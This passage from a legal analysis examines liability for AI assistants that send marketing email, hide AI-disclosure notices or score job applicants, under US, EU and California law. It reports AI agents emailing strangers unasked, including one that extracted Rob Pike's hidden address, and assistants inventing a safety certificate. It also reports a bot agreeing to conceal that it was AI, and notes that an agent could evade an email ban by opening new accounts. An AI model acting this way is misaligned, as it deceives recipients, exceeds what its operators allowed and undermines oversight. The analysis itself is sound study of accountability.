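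Voice calls carry more risk. In February 2024, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the Act. The restriction on artificial voices doesn't depend on an autodialer, so a single sales call to one chef's mobile phone can break it. Telemarketing calls require written consent. The FCC's ruling is also an interpretation of the statute, so courts need not accept it after McLaughlin, but it would be hard to argue that a synthetic voice is not artificial.

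The 2024 ruling settled how to classify the call but left open who counts as its sender. In the New Hampshire case, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million and reached a $1 million settlement with Lingo Telecom, which had carried them. Both penalties concerned false information about the calling number. The FCC did not pursue the maker of the voice-cloning software.

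A 2025 case against an AI calling company doesn't settle the matter either. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Air AI, which sold software that it said could hold sales calls in place of human staff. The FTC alleged that Air AI had misled small businesses about what they would earn and whether they could get refunds. The business users were the alleged victims, and the case was not about who had made the calls.

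### CAN-SPAM and the choice of recipients

The TCPA doesn't cover email. The main federal law on email is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which the U.S. Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022) sets out in full. The Act applies mainly to messages whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote something, including those sent to businesses. It mostly doesn't apply to emails that only confirm an order or give warranty information.

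To "initiate" a commercial email means to originate or transmit it, or to intentionally pay or induce someone else to do so on one's behalf. Several people can initiate the same message. The "sender" is an initiator whose product the message promotes, so a company can initiate a message without being its sender.

The Act does not count "routine conveyance" as initiating a message, since otherwise every mail service would be an initiator simply by transmitting it. Routine conveyance means transmitting, routing, relaying, handling or storing a message through an automatic technical process, where another person has identified the recipients or provided their addresses. Congress evidently had in mind a service that sends a customer's newsletter to the customer's own list.

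That last condition is the difficult one when software chooses the recipients. Suppose the sales manager types "find 200 restaurants in Ohio that may need a new fryer and write to them". The wrapper company could argue that the firm identified the recipients by describing them, and that the assistant only filled in the details. But the firm described a kind of restaurant and didn't list any. If the assistant took the addresses from a database that the wrapper company maintains, the wrapper company seems to have provided them, and the exception no longer applies. The wrapper company has a much better argument if the firm uploaded its own customer list and the assistant picked names from it.

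Without the exception, the wrapper company would still be an initiator only if it had originated or transmitted the message. But if its software wrote the email, chose the address and triggered the sending, it would be hard to argue that the company did neither.

An initiator must not send a message with false routing information or a subject line that it knows, or in the circumstances should know, is likely to mislead. The message needs a working way to opt out, a postal address and, unless the recipient has already agreed to receive it, a clear indication that it is an advertisement. Once someone opts out, the sender has ten business days to stop. The same deadline applies to anyone acting for the sender who knows or should know of the request, and the Act mentions people who help by providing or selecting addresses. A wrapper company whose assistant keeps choosing people who have opted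 out could therefore break the Act even if a court considered the firm using the assistant the only initiator, provided the wrapper company had enough information to know about the opt-outs.

### The sales manager's switch in three positions

The firm can run the assistant in three ways and can switch between them by changing a setting. For email to American restaurants, the likely results under CAN-SPAM are as follows.

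| How the firm uses the assistant | What the firm still decides | Closest app | Who initiates the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each email | Recipient, wording and timing | YouMail, with more control for the user | The firm |
| The firm sets rules and the assistant sends | The kind of recipient and the occasion | YouMail | The firm; the wrapper company probably only conveys |
| The assistant picks recipients, writes and sends | The goal | Between TextMe and Glide | The firm, and arguably the wrapper company |

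With approval on, the wrapper company's software still writes the draft, and routine conveyance does not cover writing. But a person who reads a draft and sends it has adopted it. Approval also affects whether the firm knows that a message misleads. A manager who approves the subject line "Your order is ready" for an email to a restaurant that has ordered nothing can hardly deny knowing that it misleads, even if he has approved so many drafts that day that he no longer reads them.

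In the second position, the firm might tell the assistant to write to any restaurant that asked for a quote and hasn't answered for 14 days. This resembles YouMail because the message responds to something the recipient did, and the firm has decided who gets it. But a YouMail user decided what the text said, while the assistant writes each email itself. The firm is still the initiator, but it is harder to prove that it knew a subject line was misleading, because nobody at the firm has seen it. The Act partly addresses this by also covering knowledge "fairly implied" from the circumstances. A firm that had already received complaints about invented orders would have trouble pleading ignorance, but one that had switched on automatic sending the day before might succeed. Automatic sending can also create a separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

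In the third position, the firm can't avoid responsibility by saying that it never chose the recipients. Either the firm originated the email using the assistant as its tool, or the wrapper company originated it and the firm paid for that service. The firm could argue that it asked only for more sales and never intended any email. That argument might work if the assistant's ability to send email was hidden, but not if a manager turned on a switch named "Send emails without approval".

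The wrapper company's design matters most here, because the company decided whether the assistant may search the web for addresses, whether it checks them against earlier opt-outs, and how many emails it may send in a day. If each email ends with a line promoting the assistant, the email also advertises the wrapper company's product, and the company might become a sender as well as an initiator. Including a small link in a text didn't make YouMail the text's maker, but CAN-SPAM defines "sender" separately and has no exception for small advertisements.

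In Europe, the third position is risky for the firm whether or not the wrapper company is also responsible. EU law generally requires prior consent for marketing email to individuals, with an exception for a company's existing customers, so an assistant that finds strangers' addresses will often find people the firm is not allowed to email.

Email that an AI writes and sends from a user's account seems to be growing more common. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, May 2026) describes a sharp increase in messages that appear to come from a single prompt asking an AI to find 500 writers or bloggers, write each a customised email and send it from the user's account. This is one recipient's impression, and Sloan, a writer, inferred the prompt from the messages. He finds them worse than ordinary mass mailings because the personal touches are dishonest.

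### The AI Village emails

In December 2025, AI agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails that no one had approved individually. The agents were part of AI Village, a project in which the American non-profit Sage gives models from several companies a computer, a group chat, email accounts and a goal. On 22 December the operators told them to carry out as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week, and to get confirmation from each recipient that they appreciated the act. According to the project's own page, *Do random acts of kindness!* (AI Digest, 2025), the agents mostly sent thank-you notes to programmers and teachers.

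*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) uses a project's logs to reconstruct how an AI agent sent one email when its operators had not named any recipients. The agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, chose Rob Pike, a creator of the Go programming language. It found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code contributions on GitHub, which reveals an author's email even when the profile hides it. Over about six minutes, the agent typed the address, subject and text, and clicked send. Pike was furious. Two other prominent programmers also complained. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop," and Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people is not kindness.

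On 26 December the operators changed the agents' standing instructions to forbid emailing anyone who had not contacted the agents first, and later that day they also barred contributions and comments on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's founders, acknowledged that they should probably have done so earlier. The operators already had reason to act in November, when the project reported that its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors, although the agents had invented many of the addresses.

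The new rule was an instruction, so it worked only if the agents followed it. Willison first thought removing their email accounts would be better, but realised an agent with an unrestricted computer could register for another account elsewhere. An approval step would have had the same weakness unless it covered the whole computer. He objected above all to agents emailing strangers without human review, and thinks people should decide whether to send such emails.

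CAN-SPAM's rules on commercial email would not have helped Pike, because the messages advertised nothing. A claim about unwanted thank-you notes would need some other law. The operators were clearly responsible, though. They set a goal that rewarded volume, supplied the accounts, did not restrict who could be emailed, and were able to stop the sending. Sage's role was much like that of a business user that also built its own assistant. Anthropic had supplied several of the models but had no part in running the project. The email to Pike still listed "Claude Opus 4.5" as its author, and Willison saw comments from people who were angry with Anthropic. The name in the "from" line can therefore lead people to blame the wrong company in the chain.

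### Whose words the assistant writes

Messaging law deals with unwanted contact. The restaurant owner who bought the fryer complained instead that the email was false, which raises the legal question of whose statement it was.

American contract law settled the main point before AI assistants existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to act or respond without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew of the particular terms. Under the official commentary, the program is a tool and whoever uses it is responsible for the results. If the assistant offers the fryer at a 20 per cent discount and the restaurant accepts, the firm is normally bound. Ordinary contract law still applies, so a buyer who accepted an obviously mistaken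 price of one dollar probably could not hold the firm to it.

Calling the assistant an "agent" can mislead. In agency law, a human agent who exceeds their authority might not bind the employer. The assistant is not a legal person and has no authority of its own to exceed, so a promise it makes is in principle the firm's promise, even if the firm never wanted it. A firm that wants to limit what the assistant may offer has to do so in the software or tell buyers about the limit.

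In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied a similar idea to false information. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but according to the page it linked to, the airline did not grant reductions after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal thought this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called the argument remarkable. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

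The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. Still, a business that puts a chatbot in front of customers would find the tribunal's reasoning hard to avoid, because a customer has no way to know which page or program to believe. No software supplier was a party, so the tribunal didn't consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from one. The kitchen-equipment firm would similarly answer to the restaurant owner for the invented safety certificate, and would then have to rely on its contract with the wrapper company to recover any money.

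On 28 May 2026, a German court ruled directly against an AI supplier, although in this case the supplier, Google, had also published the output. Two Munich publishers had found that a Google search for one of their names with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI summary that began "Yes" and contained accusations that they used subscription traps and frequently changed names. In LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts ordered Google not to repeat most of these statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

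German law has long been lenient with search engines, which usually have to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The Munich court gave several reasons for not extending this leniency to AI summaries. The summary had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The page listed as its main source didn't mention the publishers. Google could check a summary against those pages without contacting their authors. People also need search results to find their way around the internet, but they can manage without a summary.

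Google also argued that users know they must check what AI tells them. The court compared the summary to a newspaper headline that a reader can understand without reading the article. A newspaper is liable for such a headline even if the article corrects it. The court added that the summaries would be of little use if everyone had to check every one.

The judgment is narrower than some reports of it. The publishers obtained an injunction, which does not require fault under German law, and not damages. The court did not decide whether Google had to check a summary only after someone complained, because the publishers had complained in February and Google had not corrected the error. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

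German courts do not fully agree that a company is responsible for what its generative system produces. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, compares the Munich ruling with decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and sees the courts converging on that view. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the question. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, compares the Munich ruling with one issued in Berlin only days later, on 1 June, which rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. The Berlin court thought that users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and that the operator merely provides the technical framework. The different claims may explain part of the disagreement, but the two courts also differed on what an ordinary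 user believes.

Vetrugno goes further and applies the Munich principle to any company that places a generative system between itself and the public, as the kitchen-equipment firm does. But the court relied on the facts that Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and that Google alone could influence the algorithms. With the office assistant, the firm offers the AI to its buyers, while the wrapper company and the model vendor influence how it works. The better case against the firm is simpler and closer to Moffatt, because the email comes from the firm's address, under its name and about its goods. No recipient would take it for a summary of third-party websites, so even the Berlin reasoning gives the firm little help.

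### Blaming the AI

Air Canada's argument would now fail in California. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the vendor that trained the model, the wrapper company and the firm that uses the product.

AB 316 removes the defence that the AI acted on its own. A defendant may still dispute that its conduct caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it, and may still present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the restaurant owner sued in California, the wrapper company could not escape liability by arguing that the assistant invented the certificate by itself, but it could argue that the firm had turned off the approval step that would have caught the invention. The firm could answer that one click should never have allowed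 the assistant to send unlimited email. The owner would still have to prove a breach of some duty, because the law creates no new claim, and the court would have to decide each company's share of responsibility.

The official commentary to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act offers early support for the view that current law leaves gaps. It assumes that a program acts within the limits of its programming, but recognizes that AI might one day learn and devise its own instructions, and leaves courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happens. Courts have so far adapted easily in cases about contracts and customer service. They can hold a business responsible for unexpected statements as readily as for predictable ones, because the business chose to let software communicate on its behalf.

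Rules that depend on knowledge, like CAN-SPAM's ban on misleading subject lines, work less well when a firm reads fewer of the messages it sends, so it can improve its legal position by checking less. Harmless but unwanted messages from agents with no product to sell fall outside the rules on commercial messages. CAN-SPAM also gives ordinary recipients no right to sue. Regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers enforce it, and they are unlikely to act on behalf of a restaurant that gets too many unwanted emails.

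A rule that makes the user answerable works only if the recipient can find the user. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Schneier (2026) published a message signed as coming from an autonomous instance of Claude. According to the message, someone had given the agent a server, a few dollars in a digital wallet and 24 hours to increase the sum to ten dollars, under rules that included never claiming to be human and never borrowing its operator's identity. The second rule may have been meant to prevent impersonation, but if an agent follows it by leaving out the operator's name, the recipient has nobody to complain to.

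## Switching off the notice that a person is dealing with AI

The message Schneier published at least identified its author as software. Emails from the kitchen-equipment firm's assistant no longer do, because the sales manager switched off the AI notice. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required such notices in many cases in the EU. The duty to provide the notice falls on the company that supplied the assistant, not the firm whose manager switched it off.

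### Who has to provide the notice

Under Article 50(1), the provider of an AI system intended to deal directly with people must design and develop it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The wrapper company is the provider of the office assistant. The vendor has no duty under Article 50 for a model that other companies build into their products, although the Commission encourages vendors to help.

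The firm is a deployer, and deployers have no duty under Article 50(1). The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the duties they do have. A deployer must tell people when it uses AI to recognise their emotions or to categorise them by biometric data, such as their faces. It must also label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it.

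A sales email is none of these things, but the firm would probably have a duty of its own if the assistant phoned restaurants in a copy of the sales manager's voice. *Show your work* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Commission counts audio in podcast presenters' cloned voices as a deepfake, and a sales call in a cloned voice seems no different.

Most of the detail on Article 50(1) comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, 13 days before the duty began. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably follow the guidelines. Based on the draft, the law firm William Fry expected in *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* (2026) that authorities would have to justify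 any departure.

### How automatic sending creates the duty

The Commission finds four conditions in Article 50(1). The product must be an AI system, which rules out an ordinary out-of-office reply. It must be intended for a two-way exchange, the exchange must be direct, and the other party must be a human being. The Commission reads the second condition broadly, so the software may start the exchange. An assistant's sales email to a restaurant owner therefore meets it if the owner can answer and the assistant would then reply. The owner counts as a human being even when buying for a business, because the Commission includes people who act for a legal entity.

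Whether Article 50(1) covers the office assistant's emails depends on whether the assistant deals with recipients directly. With approval on, the assistant writes a draft and the sales manager sends it. The Commission treats this kind of contact as indirect, giving the example of customer service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate. With approval off, the assistant writes and sends the message itself, which is direct contact. Turning approval off therefore brings the emails under Article 50(1), even if their wording stays the same. The firm changes the setting, but the wrapper company has to make sure that the notice appears.

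Strictly speaking, the wrapper company's duty starts earlier, because a provider must have the notice in place when it puts the product on the market. A product that can send emails automatically therefore needs a notice from the first sale. The switch for automatic sending determines which emails must carry the notice.

Some automatic emails need no notice. A fixed text that the firm sends to everyone who has ignored a quote for 14 days resembles the rule-based messages that the Commission excludes, but the exclusion does not cover reminders that the assistant writes afresh each time.

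It is harder to say how much human attention counts as review. Under the guidelines, a provider can't avoid the notice just because a person could have stepped in. Where a product mixes AI and human replies, the AI replies need a notice unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the main people in the conversation. The Commission doesn't define proper review there, but in its passage on text about matters of public interest, it says that someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance and that checking the grammar isn't enough. DLA Piper adds that the reviewer needs enough time and information and real authority to reject the text, and that the exception no longer applies if AI changes the substance after the reviewer has signed off.

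Applying these tests to sales email is a reasonable inference. A manager who approves 200 drafts in ten minutes hasn't reviewed them in any ordinary sense, and a wrapper company that supplies an "approve all" button would struggle to argue that the manager had.

The wrapper company's duty can depend on how carefully a manager at another company reads each draft. The wrapper company can't observe that, but it can log how long each draft stayed open and whether anyone edited it. The safest design would put the notice on every email by default and drop it only when a person has opened and sent that particular draft. Proper review removes the need for a notice in the EU but, as with misleading subject lines, makes it harder for the firm to claim ignorance.

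### What the Commission asks of agents

The AI Act doesn't mention AI agents, yet much of the guidance on Article 50(1) is about them. According to the Commission, an agent that manages correspondence, makes bookings or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting, so people can tell who delegated the task and who is accountable for the result. Providers often can't know in advance whether an agent will come into contact with people. When they can't, they should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct it to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

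Both requests go further than the wording of the Act. Article 50(1) concerns systems intended to interact with people, and William Fry observed that the draft moved the threshold from certain contact to plausible contact. The duty to name the person behind the agent has even less basis in the text, which requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI. A provider could contest that duty in court and might well win.

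It would be a pity if it did, because recipients often need the name most. Schneier's correspondent did not name its operator, so it would have met only half of the Commission's request. The kitchen-equipment firm's emails meet only the other half, because they come from the firm's address but no longer mention AI.

Providers can choose the form of the notice. For an email that an agent has written, the Commission suggests a label at the top. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, and neither is hidden metadata or a general banner saying that a website uses AI. Signing the email as the firm's "assistant" would not work either, since a human assistant might sign the same way.

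One prominent notice before the first contact is usually enough, but each new person is entitled to one. If the restaurant owner hands the conversation to her chef, the assistant must tell the chef too. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as complaints handling and financial advice. The assistant must also identify itself when someone asks what it is, or when the exchange suggests that the person is confused, for example if the owner writes that it was nice to meet the sender at the trade fair.

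### Obvious cases and fines

A provider does not have to give notice where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The provider has to show that it is obvious, and the Commission would accept this only where there is "almost no doubt left". It accepts coding assistants that only professional developers can use and internal assistants for trained staff, but not helpdesk chatbots, because customers may think a person wrote the replies. It gives no weight to the public's general awareness that chatbots exist. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

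On this reading, the wrapper company probably needs no notice in the window where the firm's trained staff ask for drafts, but it can't rely on the exception when emails go to restaurants. A professional audience can count in a provider's favour, but restaurant owners have no special knowledge of AI, and a well-written email under a salesperson's name gives them no sign that they are dealing with it.

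The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two, so a wrapper company with a turnover of €4 million could face at most €120,000. National market surveillance authorities will handle most cases. The EU's AI Office is responsible mainly where one company supplies both the model and the product. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, including the restaurant owner, but she won't get compensation by doing so.

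Products already on the market got no extra time to comply with Article 50(1), but they got until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The marks are required even when a person approves the content. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) reports an exception for text of 200 tokens or fewer, roughly 150 English words, which would cover many sales emails. The law firm describes marking plain text as technically difficult and controversial among developers, partly because some methods slightly change the text.

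### Three ways to remove the notice

| How the notice disappears | Who breaches Article 50(1) | Basis for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapper company offers a "hide notice" switch and the firm uses it | The wrapper company | The Act puts the design duty on the provider; the guidelines support this reading |
| The firm removes the notice by means the product doesn't offer | Probably nobody | The Act gives the firm no such duty; the guidelines limit the wrapper company's |
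| The firm modifies the product and runs it under its own name | The firm | An example in the non-binding guidelines |

The running example belongs in the first row. Under the guidelines, a provider must make sure that people receive the information throughout the life of the system as supplied. The wrapper company built the switch into the system it supplied, so it also designed the version without a notice. It could argue that it shipped the assistant with the notice visible and that the customer chose to hide it, but the provider's duty applies whoever the deployer is.

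A contract term telling customers to keep the notice on would do little to help the wrapper company if its settings page lets them hide the notice. On the separate question of AI output that reaches the EU, Slaughter and May notes that other Commission guidance casts doubt on relying on usage terms alone.

It is less clear when the breach begins. The duty concerns design, which suggests that offering the switch may itself be a breach, but a regulator would probably wait for a customer to use it. The switch also has legitimate uses, such as for a customer outside the EU who sends no emails there, or one whose staff review every message. The wrapper company could keep the switch but let it work only while message approval is on. The notice would then return as soon as the sales manager turned on automatic sending.

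In the second case, the product has no such switch. The firm asks an IT contractor to set up a mail server rule that deletes the first line of every outgoing email, which contains the notice. The wrapper company designed the system as Article 50(1) requires, and the Commission ties its responsibility to the system as the company placed it on the market. The firm removed the notice but had no duty to keep it. Article 25, which can turn a customer into a provider, applies only to high-risk systems, and a sales assistant isn't one. The restaurants receive no notice, and nobody seems to have broken Article 50(1).

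A regulator might still try to hold the wrapper company responsible by arguing that a one-line plain-text notice was too easy to delete, or that the company should have acted once it learned of the deletion. Neither argument has much support in the Act, which expressly requires robustness for the machine-readable marks in Article 50(2) but not for the notice in Article 50(1).

Many cases will probably fall between the first two rows. Suppose the firm types "never mention that you are AI" into the box where customers give the assistant standing instructions. The wrapper company provided the box, though not for that purpose. *AB 410* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how easily this can happen. The magazine WIRED tested a customer service bot from the calling company Bland AI in a mock call from a dermatology office. The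 bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but it readily agreed to keep this from the patient. The Commission expects providers to design systems that identify themselves when asked, so a notice that a customer can cancel with one sentence looks like the provider's failure.

In the third case, the firm trains the assistant further on its own sales emails, gives it a new name and lets it write to restaurants without a notice. In a very similar example from the Commission, a company that modifies another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. This applies even though the firm uses the product only for its own sales, because a company that builds a chatbot for its own use also counts as a provider. The firm then has to provide both the notice and the machine-readable marks.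 The wrapper company remains responsible for the original product.

In the Commission's example, the firm both rebrands and modifies the assistant, and it is uncertain whether a firm that does only one of these is a provider. A firm that only puts its own name on the assistant has developed nothing, so it doesn't clearly meet the general definition of a provider. Under Article 25, a new name alone can make a company a provider, but that article covers only high-risk systems. The guidelines also set no minimum for how much a company has to modify. Choosing a friendlier tone on the settings page is presumably too little and retraining is enough, but a firm that adds long instructions and connects several tools can't be sure whether it counts as a provider.

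### Unfair commercial practices

In the first two cases, the firm deliberately hid the AI but did not breach Article 50(1). The main remaining legal route against the firm is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which prohibits businesses from misleading consumers by what they say or leave out. The Commission confirms that Article 50(1) does not displace this law.

The directive does not cover restaurants, however, because it protects only consumers. Some countries extend similar protection to business buyers, as Germany does in its law against unfair competition. The firm's exposure therefore depends partly on where its buyers are.

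Even where such a law applies, the deception must be likely to affect a buyer's decision. According to the Commission, the use of AI can be an essential characteristic of a service such as a virtual coach or an AI companion. But using AI to write a sales email about a fryer doesn't change the fryer. Someone bringing a case would do better to rely on a particular false statement, such as a nonexistent salesperson's claim to have installed forty of these fryers.

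The route against this firm is therefore narrow. It would be wider if the firm sold to households, especially if the assistant was presented as a named adviser with years of experience, because hiding the AI would then be part of a broader lie about who was giving the advice.

### California's duty on the person using the bot

California's first law on the subject, in force since 2019, applies to the person using the software. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), it prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the user also intends to knowingly deceive the person about the message's content in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear and conspicuous disclosure protects the user from liability.

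The kitchen-equipment firm would probably not be liable under this law, although the law targets conduct like its own. The manager hid the notice so that buyers would not find out about the AI, which is strong evidence of the first kind of intent. But he didn't know that the assistant had invented a safety certificate, so it would be hard to show that he knowingly deceived anyone about what the message said.

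The definitions are another obstacle. A bot is defined as an automated online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person, but the firm's staff also write from the sales address. "Online" refers to public-facing websites and applications, which fits a chat window better than email. The wrapper company faces even less legal risk because it sells the bot and normally doesn't use it to talk to the buyers.

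California lawmakers tried to widen the rule with AB 410. As introduced, the bill would have required the bot itself to disclose what it was before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked. The Assembly committee moved the duty to the person who uses the bot and added a way to enforce it, which was sensible because a court cannot fine a program. The bill reached the state Senate, but a committee held it back on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), so it never changed the 2019 law.

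The governor signed a narrower bill, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text. A business with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not represent a customer service chatbot as human. It must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled, whatever the business intended. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law contains no urgency clause, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

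AB 1609 comes closest to being the opposite of the EU rule. If a large retailer buys a chatbot and uses the supplier's switch to hide the AI notice, the retailer is responsible in California, while the supplier is responsible in Europe. The kitchen-equipment firm is far too small for AB 1609 to apply, and the law also excludes communication channels that serve only other businesses.

### California's duty through the licence

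A third approach works through the contract between supplier and customer. SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, took effect on the same day as Article 50 but requires a different kind of disclosure. A covered provider must embed a "latent disclosure" in the images, video and audio that its system generates, which is information in the file identifying the provider, the system, and the date and time. The law doesn't cover text, so it would not apply to the firm's emails, but it would apply to an AI-generated picture of a fryer in a brochure.

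Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the licensing rule as it stood in August. A provider's contracts had to require licensees to keep the system's ability to add the disclosure. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled that ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system.

That version lasted less than two months. SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, gave providers an alternative to revocation. According to the text CalMatters (2026) publishes, a provider that knows a licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies must, within 72 hours, either terminate the licensee's right to use the system or notify the licensee of the breach. A notified licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report which it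 has done. If it reports nothing, or reports that it did neither, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General.

SB 1000 also changed who counts as a provider by removing the original law's requirement that a system have more than a million monthly visitors or users. A small wrapper company may now be a covered provider itself if it "otherwise produces" a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and for a provider, each day counts as a separate violation.

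For a wrapper company, the threat of losing a licence can be more serious than a fine. If it stripped the disclosure from a vendor's image generator, the vendor could terminate the licence, and all the wrapper company's customers would lose the feature. But this depends on the provider knowing about the change. SB 1000 states that providers have no duty to monitor or investigate what licensees do, so a vendor that never checks will have nothing to report. The rule also applies only when a licensee modifies the system. A firm that uses a separate program to remove the data from finished pictures has not modified the system, much like the firm with the mail-server rule.

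### Comparing the three approaches

The EU's choice to put the duty on the wrapper company seems the best starting point for notices in ordinary business messages. The wrapper company can build in the notice once for all its customers, so buyers get it even if a 40-person firm doesn't know the law. A duty on the user alone would let a wrapper company advertise the option to hide the notice as a feature and leave its customers to face the regulator. California's 2019 version of a user duty also requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a firm changed a setting without much thought.

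But the EU has no rule for a customer who removes a notice that the provider built in properly. A short ban on removing such notices would close most of the gap, and would require a small firm only to leave the notice in place. SB 1000 imposes a roughly similar duty on licensees that modify a system, though not for notices in conversation. Until the EU adopts a ban, providers will have to rely on their contracts. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) recommends terms that restrict the removal of marks and labels. With such a term, the wrapper company could suspend the firm's account over the mail-server rule. The restaurants could not enforce the term, and the wrapper company may not want to lose a paying customer.

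## Setting a general assistant to rank job applicants

The kitchen-equipment firm could hide the AI notice without taking on a new legal role, because Article 25 of the AI Act turns customers into providers only where high-risk systems are involved. Hiring is a high-risk area. When the firm's office manager switched on the assistant's scoring tool and used it to score CVs, she may have made a firm of 40 people the provider of a recruitment system, with the same duties as a company that builds such systems. Those duties may instead have stayed with the wrapper company, depending largely on how it had described the scoring tool in documents she had probably never read.

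The firm has some time to find out, because the high-risk duties for hiring tools don't apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed them. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the standards bodies are still working on the rest.

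### What makes a hiring tool high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. For recruitment, it covers systems intended to place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, are the fullest official interpretation of this wording, but even the final version will not be binding. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives 23 June as the end of the public consultation on the draft.

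In the draft, evaluating a candidate means any assessment of suitability, whether by score, ranking or written judgement. It is enough for the system to appreciably influence the hiring decision, for example by producing a shortlist, even if it doesn't make the decision. In one of the draft's examples, which is very close to the office assistant, a tool compares CVs with a job description and returns a "top 5 candidates" list or labels such as "high fit". The European Commission classes this tool as high-risk, even though recruiters are free to overrule it.

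The office manager can't avoid the high-risk classification by reading every CV herself, because it depends on the system's purpose, which a human reviewer doesn't change. Human oversight is itself one of the requirements for high-risk systems. The rule for AI notices is different, since an email doesn't need one if a person properly reviews it.

The Act exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The draft applies these exemptions to software that schedules interviews, confirms an applicant's bar membership, or organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search. But a system that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work,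 so scoring an applicant against a job description very likely counts as profiling.

The same software can be high-risk in one use and not in another. If the office manager had used the scoring tool only on quotes from cleaning companies, that use would not have been high-risk under Annex III. The draft makes an exception where scoring self-employed people's offers amounts to choosing between the people themselves.

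### Three ways to become the provider

Article 25, in the amended version on the European Commission's website, lists three ways a customer, or anyone else in the chain, can become the provider of a high-risk system.

A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, as a recruitment agency would if it offered a vendor's hiring tool to employers under its own brand. Article 25 allows the agency and the vendor to allocate the duties differently by contract, but only in the case of rebranding. A company also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Finally, a company becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. This route matters most for an office assistant because Article 25 expressly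 includes general-purpose systems in it.

A provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of the data used to develop it, write technical documentation, design it for human oversight, and make it accurate and robust. Before the system goes into service, the provider must also show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements, and register it in an EU database. A deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs, and tell applicants that it is using the system.

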